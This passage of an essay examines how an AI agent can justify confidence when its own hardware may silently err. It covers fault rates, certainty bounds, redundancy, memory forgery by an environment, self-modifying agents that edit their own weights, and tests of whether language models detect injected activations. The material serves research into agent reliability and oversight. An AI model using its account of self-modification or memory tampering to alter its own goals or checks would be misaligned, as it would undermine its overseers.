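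Language models also give varying answers when neither the chip nor the compiler is at fault. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Both results follow the rules of computer arithmetic, and the mathematical description of a language model doesn't specify which order to use.

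In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because a server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the GPU's programs split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The answer to one person's question therefore depends on how busy the server is.

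After the researchers rewrote the GPU programs to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten programs took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead reduce the rounding by storing a model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

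An engineer can often tell these causes apart by running the same compiled program, with the same inputs and batch, on several chips of one type. A defective chip gives a different result from the rest. A compiler fault produces the same wrong result on all of them, one that conflicts with the source code. If all the chips give the same result but it changes with the batch size, and the source code leaves the order of addition open, nothing has malfunctioned.

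An agent could in principle predict the Feynman answers exactly from a purely abstract description if that description included the order of additions and the number of other people using the server.

### The measured rates

No row in the table below gives an error rate per operation for a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues' figures come closest to a rate per operation, but they count wrong output values, each of which takes thousands of operations to compute, and they cover only servers already known to be faulty.

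| What was counted | Rate | How uncertain | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective processors in large fleets (Meta, Alibaba) | 0.4 to 1 per 1,000 devices | Good to a factor of a few; tests miss many defects | Often, with the same data and conditions |
| Wrong outputs from a defective processor (*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes*) | about 7 per chip-year | A median; individual chips vary widely | The same chips err again |
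| Wrong outputs from a defective AI accelerator in training (same source) | about 8 per chip-year | As above | The same chips err again |
| Training interruptions traced to silent errors (Llama 3) | 1 per 400 GPU-years | Six events; unnoticed errors not included | Not reported |
| Wrong values in forward attention, faulty servers (Ma and colleagues) | from none to 3 per 100 values | 15 servers; monitoring may lower the rate | Recurs on the same server, in bursts |
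| Corrupted data in storage (CERN, 2007) | about 1 per billion bytes | Old, and known here at second hand | Damage permanent; cause not given |

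## How certain an agent can be when its own hardware may have erred

Silent hardware errors are rare, but one could affect any conclusion an agent computes. This limits how confident the agent can justifiably be, even about a theorem it has proved.

### The certainty bound

Let X be a conclusion, such as "this number is prime", and let A mean that the agent's reasoning about X ran correctly. The rules of probability give

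P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A flawless argument makes P(X|A) equal to 1, but it has no effect on what happens when the argument ran incorrectly. Write p for the chance of a fault, P(not A), and s for the chance that X is true even so, P(X|not A). Then

P(X) ≤ 1 − p(1 − s)

The right-hand side is the certainty bound, the highest probability the agent can justify giving X. If p is 10^−12 and X has a 50% chance of being true after a fault, the bound is 1 − 5 × 10^−13.

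In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used this formula to criticize scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. Scientists who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion have estimated only P(X|A), because their calculation leaves out the chance that they made a mistake. Suppose their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate.

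An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Hardware faults and human slips both cause calculation errors, and Ord and colleagues estimate that people make about one slip per thousand simple calculations. A 10^−12 chance of a hardware fault is negligible by comparison, so hardware hardly ever limits how certain an agent can be about the weather or the economy. It becomes the main limit in arithmetic and formal proof, where little else can go wrong.

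In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses odds to argue more generally that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 1. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and evidence multiplies the odds. One bit of evidence doubles them, so an agent that starts at even odds and receives n bits ends at 2^n to 1. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, which would take infinitely strong evidence to reach.

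The certainty bound stops the agent much earlier. The table shows the chance that the agent is wrong about X if it starts at even odds and all its evidence favors X.

| Evidence for X | Perfect hardware | Fault chance of 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 9.5 × 10^−7 |
| 30 bits | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 9.3 × 10^−10 |
| 40 bits | 9.1 × 10^−13 | 1.4 × 10^−12 |
| 50 bits | 8.9 × 10^−16 | 5.0 × 10^−13 |
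| 100 bits | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 5.0 × 10^−13 |

Up to about 40 bits, the agent can forget about its hardware. Beyond that, more evidence adds almost nothing.

In a companion essay, *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky explains what such numbers imply. Someone who is 99.99% sure that 2 + 2 = 4 should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do this even with statements like "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999999999%, a person would have to make a trillion statements. The essay says this would take a hundred lifetimes, but at its own rate of about a million statements a year, it would take more than ten thousand. This arithmetic error gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about such high confidence.

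A computer can make a trillion statements about arithmetic in minutes, so the limit on its certainty can be measured. The 10^−12 figure is only an illustration, and it is too optimistic for long calculations. Large fleets average about one silent error per processor in 140 years, which gives a day-long calculation about a one in 50,000 chance of a fault. Suppose the agent knows nothing more about its processor, and any such error would spoil the result, leaving it as likely to be right as wrong. The agent's confidence in the result then can't exceed 1 − 10^−5, and 17 bits of evidence are enough to reach that limit.

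### Testing for primes

Encryption programs need prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Trying every possible factor of such a number would take too long, so the programs use faster tests that can give wrong answers. The Fermat test uses the fact that if n is prime, a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for any whole number a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 9, 2^9 is 512, which leaves 8 instead of 2, so 9 must be composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself.

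A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the Fermat test for primality for every base a. Only 255 of them are below 100 million. In the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Hal Abelson and Gerald Sussman point out that a very large number chosen at random is less likely to be a Carmichael number than cosmic radiation is to make the computer err during the test. They write that rejecting the test because of Carmichael numbers but not because of cosmic rays "illustrates the difference between mathematics and engineering". The passage is quoted in *On the Unreliability of Programs*, an essay on Gwern.net.

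The Rabin-Miller test checks whether a number is prime in a series of rounds, each using a new random number. A prime passes every round, while any composite number passes a given round with a probability of at most 1/4. The chance that a composite number passes 20 rounds is therefore at most 4^−20, or about 9 × 10^−13. If the chance of a hardware fault is 10^−12, the hardware is then a bigger source of doubt than the mathematics.

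Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, estimated the fault chance from data on Google's computers. A memory module has about an 8% chance of an error in a year. For a module of 4 gigabytes, this works out at 10^−19 per bit per second, so over a month a given bit flips with a probability of 2.6 × 10^−13. If flipping that bit makes the program accept every number as prime, the chance of accepting a composite number after k rounds is

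4^−k (1 − p) + p

where p is 2.6 × 10^−13. Cryptographers typically aim for 2^−128, which should take 64 rounds. On these figures, the flipped bit becomes the likelier cause of a false result after 21 rounds, and the other 43 rounds achieve almost nothing. The program remains more than 2^80 times as likely to accept a composite number as its designers intended.

A single flipped bit can be enough to make a program give the wrong answer. Gunn and colleagues compiled a simple program that tests whether a number is prime by trying possible factors. In the compiled code, the instruction that returns "composite" differed by one bit from the instruction that returns "prime".

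Only faults that turn "composite" into "prime" count toward p. If a fault makes the program reject a prime, the user has to spend some time finding another one, and most faults in the module affect data unrelated to the test. The module has a 0.7% chance of an error in a month, about 25 billion times the chance that the one critical bit flips. An agent that used the module's total error rate as p would be far too cautious. It needs to use the chance of a fault that would produce this particular answer when the answer is wrong.

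The program's answer can change the chance that the hardware has erred. About one in a thousand numbers of the size used in cryptography is prime. If the program works, it passes about one random number in a thousand, but if the critical bit has flipped, it passes all of them. A pass therefore makes the fault a thousand times as likely as before and raises the chance that the number is composite to about 2.6 × 10^−10. An agent has more reason to suspect its hardware when a result is more surprising.

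Error-correcting memory almost eliminates this fault. Gunn and colleagues find that, with a code that detects two flipped bits and a check every tenth of a second, memory errors raise the chance of a false acceptance above the target by only about one part in 10^14. Their calculation assumes that bits flip independently and covers only memory, not the processor's arithmetic.

### Repeating the calculation

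If a flipped bit affects every round of checking on a computer, further rounds on that computer can't reveal it. A second computer may help, because if each machine has a probability p of a fault and the faults are independent, the probability that both go wrong is p². For p = 10^−12, that is 10^−24.

Now suppose that a share b of each machine's faults are common-cause failures, which affect all the machines together. The chance that n machines all go wrong is then about

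bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

With b at 1%, a second machine reduces the chance from 10^−12 to 10^−14 instead of 10^−24. Adding more machines makes almost no further difference, because the chance can't fall below bp. To lower that limit, the agent has to make the machines less alike, for example by using processors of different designs. Chips of the same design can share a fault, as with the Pentium's division fault, which was in 3 to 5 million chips according to Ord and colleagues.

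Agreement between two machines is more informative when the results being compared are long. Two machines that answer a yes-or-no question at random agree half the time, but two random 64-bit numbers match only once in about 2 × 10^19 tries. Agreement on a long number therefore nearly rules out independent random faults, though it is no evidence against a fault the machines share.

If two equally reliable machines disagree, the agent knows that one of them is wrong but not which. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes the same situation in a restaurant. Two friends with equally good records work out their share of the bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Until they recheck, each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

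Additional test results that agree can make a conclusion less likely. Gunn and colleagues imagine a Roman pot found in Britain that was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops whose clay tests positive 90% of the time wherever the workshop is. The probability that the pot is British peaks at 95% after five positive results in a row. After 20, it has fallen to 62%, because a test that is wrong 30% of the time should have come out negative a few times by then, and the unbroken run suggests that the pot came from one of the unusual workshops.

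Unlike the pot tests, working computers nearly always agree with each other, so an agent usually has no reason to be suspicious when a hundred of them do. As more machines agree, its confidence levels off at the bound instead of falling. The pot tests are a better guide to checks that often fail even when nothing is wrong, such as a noisy sensor or a quick approximate test.

### Checking a proof

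A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a simple program, called a proof checker, to verify it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its checker has a bug that would make it accept this particular proof even if the proof were wrong, and a 10^−12 chance that any given machine has a fault. Running the same checker on a second machine leaves the chance of a bug at one in a thousand. Running a second, independently written checker on the same machine reduces the chance that both have such a bug to one in a million, which is still a million times the chance of a hardware fault. Using different programs on different machines reduces both risks, but on these numbers nearly all the benefit comes from the second program.

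Both checkers can still be wrong for the same reason. The agent may have mistranslated the theorem before giving it to them, or the same faulty compiler may have processed both programs. The agent also has to read the two verdicts, and a fault then could turn "rejected" into "accepted". The reliability of this last step limits the agent's confidence, much as the reliability of the last gate limits that of von Neumann's majority circuits. But reading two verdicts takes far fewer operations than checking a long proof, so a fault is much less likely.

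A conclusion that took a huge amount of work to find may be easy to check, and agents can take advantage of this. Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime, but in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors was hard, and he could have made many errors in the process, but anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. For such conclusions, p is the chance of a fault during the check, not during the search.

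The bound also depends on s, the chance that the theorem is true even if the checking went wrong. For human mathematicians, s is surprisingly high. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, another essay on Gwern.net, collects many cases of wrong proofs of true theorems. Olga Taussky-Todd, for example, spent three years correcting the many errors in David Hilbert's papers for his collected works, and she repaired every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that mathematicians are good at choosing true statements to prove. An agent that generates statements mechanically and keeps whatever its checker accepts has no such advantage. For the statement that a random large number is prime, s is about one in a thousand.

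### Should logical truths have probability 1?

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. On this view, an agent that is less than certain of a theorem is making a mistake, however unreliable its hardware is. Philosophers call such an agent's beliefs incoherent because they break the rules of probability.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, shows that coherence conflicts with reasonable self-doubt. Suppose a logician proves a complicated theorem T and checks the proof several times. Let M be the claim that T is false and the logician believes it because of a mistake in reasoning. The logician has made mistakes before, so M deserves some small probability. If M is true, T is false, so T's negation must be at least as probable as M. The logician should therefore be less than certain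 of T, even though T is a logical truth.

Christensen rejects what he calls the Certainty Argument. According to this argument, a proof of T also proves that M is false, so someone who has the proof has the best possible reason to be certain that T is true and M is false. In Christensen's example, a logician finishes the proof and then learns that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of people, who notice nothing except sweaty palms, and the logician's palms are sweaty. It would be absurd for the logician to remain certain of T, yet the Certainty Argument would apply just as well as before. Even someone who happens to be immune, and whose proof is correct, has no good reason to ignore the news about the drug.

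A hardware fault is like a very rare dose of this drug. The agent doesn't notice the fault, and a faulty proof looks the same to it as a sound one. The story shows that a correct proof doesn't justify certainty if the agent can't tell whether the proof is correct.

Christensen accepts that an agent's doubt about its own reasoning creates a problem for coherence, and that the problem extends to everyday beliefs. If one claim logically implies another but the agent isn't quite sure that it does, the agent may give the first claim a different probability from the two claims together, even though these are logically equivalent. Christensen concludes that some ideals of rationality conflict when an agent has limited information.

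The philosopher Hartry Field defines evidence by its effect on "ideal credibility", which ignores a thinker's limited ability to compute. On this definition, news about a drug or a faulty chip isn't evidence about a logical truth. Christensen replies that even a flawless thinker can receive misleading evidence that it is flawed, and that a rational thinker respects even misleading evidence.

In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to accept that ordinary people should lose confidence in a theorem when they learn that their reasoning is unreliable, but he disagrees about ideally rational agents. In his view, such an agent doesn't need reasoning to arrive at logical truths, so news that reasoning is unreliable gives it no grounds to doubt them.

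Schwarz's view may be right for an agent outside the world, whose beliefs don't depend on any physical process. An embedded agent has to run a computation to find out whether a theorem is true, so it is in the same position as Christensen's logician. The objection from logical truth therefore doesn't refute the bound on certainty for agents that run on computers. It does show that such an agent can't follow standard probability theory in full and needs some way to be uncertain about the results of calculations.

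### Evidence about one's own reasoning

In philosophy, higher-order evidence is evidence about whether someone's thinking is reliable. Sherrilyn Roush's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Christensen's example of a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. The pilot then notices that the plane is above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment without their knowing it. The altimeter reading is a reason for the pilot to doubt the calculation, even though it gives no information about the fuel. Someone on the ground who made the same calculation from the same instruments would not have that reason.

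If a log shows that an agent's supply voltage dropped while it was proving a theorem, the agent has reason to recheck the proof. The log gives an identical copy that proved the same theorem on another machine no reason to doubt its own proof. Two agents with the same program and the same information can therefore be justified in having different levels of confidence, depending on where each is running.

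An agent that models its computer purely as an abstract machine can't use evidence such as the voltage log, because it has no reason to connect voltage with mathematics. In effect, it sets p to zero. An agent needs only an average error rate, and no physics, to respect the certainty bound. To learn from the voltage log, it also needs to know, from experience or otherwise, that low voltage makes errors more likely.

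### Judging reliability on the same hardware

An agent that calculates the chance that its hardware has erred does so on that same hardware, so the estimate could be wrong. Its estimate of how likely that is could also be wrong, and so on without end. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully account for its own possible failure, since that would take a further argument.

But in ordinary cases the later corrections are tiny. Suppose the agent's estimate of p is 10^−12, with a 10^−12 chance that a fault corrupted it. Even if the true chance of a fault would then be as high as one in a thousand, this possibility adds only 10^−15 to the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply similarly to readers who apply the paper's argument to the paper itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were mistaken, a risk of one in a billion would still rise about a hundredfold, to one in 10 million.

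Applying the certainty bound doesn't force an agent to keep lowering its confidence. Suppose an agent knows how confident it is in a claim and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is confident and wrong. It must then give the claim's negation a probability of at least 5%, so its confidence can be at most 95%, as Roush points out. Once it has made this correction, it has no reason to make another for the same doubt. The bound works the same way, with p(1 − s) in place of 5%.

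The calculation of 10^−15 assumes that a fault in the agent's estimate is independent of a fault in its reasoning, but a single defective core could cause both. In the worst case, a fault produces a false theorem and overwrites the stored value of p with zero, leaving the agent completely certain and wrong. The bound determines how confident an agent should be, but a damaged agent may not follow it. An agent can therefore know its own p only to a limited extent, and a good estimate needs information from elsewhere, such as tests on other machines.

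Roush's own approach treats a person's beliefs like the readings of an instrument. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still useful to someone who knows about the error. Likewise, researchers can measure how often people are right when they say they are 90% sure, and anyone who knows the result can adjust their own confidence to match. Nobody could collect enough data to do this precisely for one person, but it is much easier for a computer. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second can do a trillion in 17 minutes, while a second machine checks the answers. But a processor that does well on random multiplications may still err on the particular numbers in a proof, because many defects affect only certain values.

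People sometimes give up a belief because they doubt the reasoning behind it, and sometimes keep the belief despite the doubt. Schoenfield (2022) argues that no reasoning aimed at truth can settle which to do on a given occasion, and that there is therefore no principled way to take some doubts seriously without ending up doubting everything. The certainty bound avoids part of this problem because the agent keeps its reasoning and its conclusion, and only lowers its confidence by a measured amount. But the bound can't justify the agent's trust in the measurements and arithmetic behind it, because the agent needs that trust before it can calculate any bound.

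### Minds too damaged to use probabilities

A commenter on *Infinite Certainty* argues that if logic is in doubt, so is probability theory, and then probabilities are no help. Similarly, an agent whose hardware is too damaged to do simple arithmetic can't calculate a bound on its certainty.

Most faults that engineers have found do much less damage than that. The core that calculated 1.1⁵³ as zero got 1.1⁵² right, and a flipped bit may change only one answer. An agent can therefore hold one false belief while the rest of its reasoning works well, including its reasoning about probability. The objection does not apply to these faults, which are the main reason for having a bound.

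An agent can acknowledge a small chance that its hardware has failed completely, but it can't use that chance to decide what to do. In an interview with the magazine 3:16 AM, Christensen imagines getting excellent evidence of having taken a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to correct for the drug. Christensen asks how it would be rational to respond and admits, "It beats me." Roush likewise notes that a thinker may need to hold some things fixed to doubt others. When an agent calculates p for a practical purpose, it should count only faults that would leave it able to act on the result.

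### Reasoning as if the hardware were sound

One might accept the bound and still argue that an agent should ignore it when making decisions. If the agent's reasoning is broken, its choices will be more or less random whatever its policy. Its policy matters only if its reasoning works, so the agent should act as if its reasoning does work.

This is right for faults that affect the decision itself. But if a fault corrupted a proof yesterday and left today's decision process intact, the agent can still, for example, check the proof on another machine or choose a reversible option.

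Christensen says that a person who has proved a theorem shouldn't bet a house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in 6 million, and few people can be that sure of a complicated proof. An agent whose confidence is at the bound of 1 − 5 × 10^−13 should take the bet, since its expected loss is less than a millionth of a dollar, and should refuse only if the stake exceeded $100 billion. An agent that always reasoned as if its hardware were sound would accept the bet at any stake. Whether an agent makes the opposite mistake, rechecking finished work forever because some doubt always remains, depends on how it weighs the effort of another check.

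## Whether an agent can trust its memory and its future reasoning

The certainty bound accounts for faults that occur while an agent is reasoning. But the agent also relies on its records of what it has seen and done, and on future versions of itself, and a fault can change either.

### When the world can rewrite the record

AIXI has a perfect memory by definition. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, the environment responds to each action with an entire history, true or forged, instead of a single observation. This history becomes the agent's memory for the next turn. The agent's program can't be altered and has unlimited computing power. At first, the agent doesn't suspect that its memory could be false.

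The agent can prove that some histories are false. It can work out what its policy would have done at each point in the recorded history, and if any recorded action differs, the history is false. For example, suppose an agent always raises the alarm when it sees smoke. If it finds a record of smoke with no alarm, something in the record must be wrong.

Many forgeries pass this test because the environment can build them mostly from actions the agent really chose. Suppose that after every ten turns, the environment deletes the last five from the agent's memory and changes the last observation that remains. The agent chose all the remaining actions before that observation, and it will choose its later actions in response to the changed version, so every recorded action agrees with π. After 1,000 turns, the environment has altered the memory 100 times and the history is only about 500 turns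 long, but the agent can't discover this from its memory alone, however much it computes. The environment can also use this method to find out how the agent responds to many situations that the agent won't remember.

Orseau and Ring prove both results. A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing turns, because the history would be too short for the time that had passed. For agents with such a clock, Orseau and Ring offer arguments rather than proofs. An agent that seeks reward or tries to predict its observations will settle into a predictable routine in some worlds. If it ends up always outputting 1, whether it sees endless 0s or endless 1s, the environment can swap one history for the other on every turn without creating a contradiction.

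An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to deceive. Orseau had already shown that such an agent eventually learns which world it is in. It couldn't do this if its actions were always predictable, because two worlds could differ only in how they respond to actions it never takes. Anyone forging its history will therefore eventually record an action the agent would not have taken, and can make only a finite number of alterations undetected. Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this argument, since a forger might have some simple rule that turns a true history into a false but consistent one.

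Orseau and Ring's last theorem describes an environment in which an agent that chooses at random does better than any deterministic agent. The environment records the agent's second action and from then on gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Whenever it gives 0, it resets the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it receives 0 forever. Orseau and Ring give the average reward for an agent that picks at random from |A| actions as 1/|A|, but by their own rules it should be 1 − 1/|A|, because every action except one is rewarded. The two figures are equal when there are two actions, and the theorem holds with either figure. A program that generates pseudo-random numbers would not help, because the environment would reset the generator along with the rest of the memory. The agent needs a physical source of randomness,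 which a deterministic abstract machine doesn't have.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to judge how likely each explanation of it is, without even knowing how many turns have passed. This leads in a circle, because its past actions depend on what it expected to do later, and its future actions depend on what it thinks it did before. Orseau and Ring break the circle by treating all past sequences of actions as equally likely. The probability of a memory m is then

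ρ*(m) = Σ w_q γ_t / (Γ|A|^t)

The sum covers every combination of environment q, time t and sequence of t actions that would leave the agent with memory m. The prior probability of q is w_q, and the weight of time t is γ_t/Γ. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

These theorems describe what some environment could do, often one designed around the agent's policy. A random hardware fault is more likely to leave a contradiction, but only if the agent would have acted differently on the true data. If a flipped bit changes a stored temperature from 20 to 21 degrees and the agent would act the same way at both, the check misses the change. The check also requires a deterministic policy and an unaltered program, so an agent that chooses at random, an approach the last theorem supports, cannot use it in this form.

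### Adding up small risks

An agent that improves its own program must also trust versions of itself that don't exist yet. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors similar to themselves, so that the same pattern repeats from one version to the next. Yudkowsky's announcement of the work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argues that self-modification should not carry a significant independent chance of catastrophe at each step. If that chance is e, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n modifications is

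1 − (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance that a single modification causes a catastrophe, is 10^−3, a million modifications will almost certainly cause one. If e is 10^−9, the chance over a million modifications is about one in a thousand. Showing by testing that e is below 10^−9, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Yudkowsky therefore considers testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. Mathematical proof is more attractive because it is as reliable as its axioms. All proved modifications share the single risk that the axioms are false, and if the axioms are true, the millionth modification is as safe as the first.

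Today's language models rely on testing when they modify themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without any training. Eight sessions included a final check on held-out problems, and the model withdrew its edit in five of them. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, working without the final check, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The larger model answered each of the 490 problems eight times, which is enough to measure a gain of a few points but not to rule out a failure that occurs once in a million answers.

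In arguing for proof, Yudkowsky assumes that self-modification will, at least at first, take place "within the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip". But a proof applies to a program, and a hardware fault can make the chip run something else. The fault can cause the proof checker to accept an invalid proof, change a bit as the agent saves its new program, or change the program later. Each modification therefore carries some chance of failure, h, that no proof can remove.

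h is very small for the checking itself. At the average rate of silent errors in large fleets, a one-second check has about a 2 in 10^10 chance of a fault, and a million such checks have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of at least one. The danger is smaller still, because a fault does harm only if it makes the checker accept a bad proof.

Hardware errors can corrupt an agent's stored program and goals at any time while it runs. If a flipped bit changes the stored goal, each later proof will correctly show that the agent's next version pursues the changed goal, so the proofs will preserve the error.

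A commenter on the announcement argues that accidental changes need only the redundancy and checksums used in any critical system. This is reasonable if someone works out how much protection is enough. To keep the total risk over a million modifications below one in a million, the risk per modification, h, must be below about 10^−12. An agent that assumes the chip is perfectly deterministic would see no reason to add that protection.

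### Trust without proof

Proof also has a logical limit that doesn't depend on hardware. Suppose an agent and its successor use the same formal system, T, and the successor will act only after proving in T that its action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent needs to know that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T can already prove. So the agent can't endorse its successor's future proofs in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this for idealized logical agents, but not a general solution for agents that reason with probabilities.

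*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance, a definition that doesn't mention proof. Stuart Armstrong had already observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

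In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the counterpart is just as good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. But we can conclude little about trust from this, because the agent leaves no decisions to a later self.

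A more realistic version chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. To prove that this version trusts itself, they have to assume that such failures don't occur, and that the agent can judge the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move. They describe their results as sketches.

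The paper ignores hardware as long as it runs the software faithfully, and assumes that self-modifications always work. The assumption that only outward behavior matters excludes other physical effects. Demski and colleagues call it unfair to punish an agent for running on one type of processor rather than another, but real hardware is often unfair in this sense. If two programs make the same choices but one heats the chip more and so causes more errors, an agent has good reason to switch to the cooler one. It may also have good reason to add error checks to its later self. By the paper's definition, such an agent doesn't trust its later self, and this distrust is justified on unreliable hardware.

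### What an agent can check from inside

A checksum is a short number calculated from stored data. If the agent recalculates it later and gets a different result, either the data or the checksum has changed. A 32-bit checksum misses a random change about once in four billion times. But the method works only if the data were correct to begin with and whatever changed them did not also update the checksum. A program with a corrupted goal will produce valid checksums for everything it saves. Encryption has a similar weakness, according to Orseau and Ring, because it can protect a memory only if the world gives the agent some control over what the memory contains.

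Repeating a calculation can reveal a temporary fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, inserted faults into three language models and found them more vulnerable while processing the prompt and producing the first token than later in the answer. They suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing. This assumes that the fault won't recur, but a permanently flipped bit in the stored weights would be present in both runs.

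Comparing the weights with a saved copy would reveal that flip, if the agent made the copy before the damage and the copy is not itself corrupt. *BitFlipScope* (2025) presents methods for locating flipped bits, either with a clean copy or from the damaged model's behavior alone, and notes that saved copies can be corrupt too. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a lightweight tool that finds and repairs harmful flips in a model's weights.

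A language model can also do the repair. Fan and colleagues made a copy of their 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise 200 times the normal spread of its values. The copy then solved none of the test problems. They told the original model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix and wrote new values. The copy then solved 33% of the math problems and regained 83% of the original's accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models either made no repair or made one that didn't work. The undamaged model did all the diagnosis and editing, so the experiment is good evidence that an undamaged model can help repair a damaged copy, but not that a damaged model can repair itself.

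An agent whose own program may be corrupt needs records that the program can't rewrite, such as an append-only log on another machine. The trusted clock in Orseau and Ring's model is a very small record of this kind. It reveals deleted turns but not forged ones, while a full log would reveal both. The agent still has to assume that its entries were correct when it sent them, that no single failure affected both machines, and that it is reading the log correctly now.

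### Whether language models notice disturbances in themselves

All these methods compare stored or computed values. An agent might also notice directly that something is wrong with its processing. Researchers have tested this by disturbing a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output.

In October 2025, Anthropic published Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a concept vector, which represents a word's meaning, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection and identified the word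 without first writing anything that revealed the word.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the open model Gemma 3 detects injections. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of ten tokens, or none, and asked which.

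Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to physical noise in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed a sentence's activations in ways that carry no meaning, either by setting some at random to zero (dropout) or by adding Gaussian noise.

| Study and model | Disturbance | Reports when disturbed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
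| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | Concept | about 20% at the best setting | 0 in 100 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | Random vector, larger | 9 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen 235B | Concept | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 405B | Concept | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 in 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | Concept | 10.8%, or 63.8% with refusals suppressed | 0%, or 7.3% with refusals suppressed |
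| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | Earlier concept | 0.3%, or 39.9% after reading that AI introspection is possible | 0.6 points higher after reading |
| Zou and colleagues, three models | Concept at one token | 44% to 66% named the right token | 11% to 37% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, eight models | Dropout or noise | for most models, at least 66% (dropout) or 96% (noise) at full strength | up to 12.6% |

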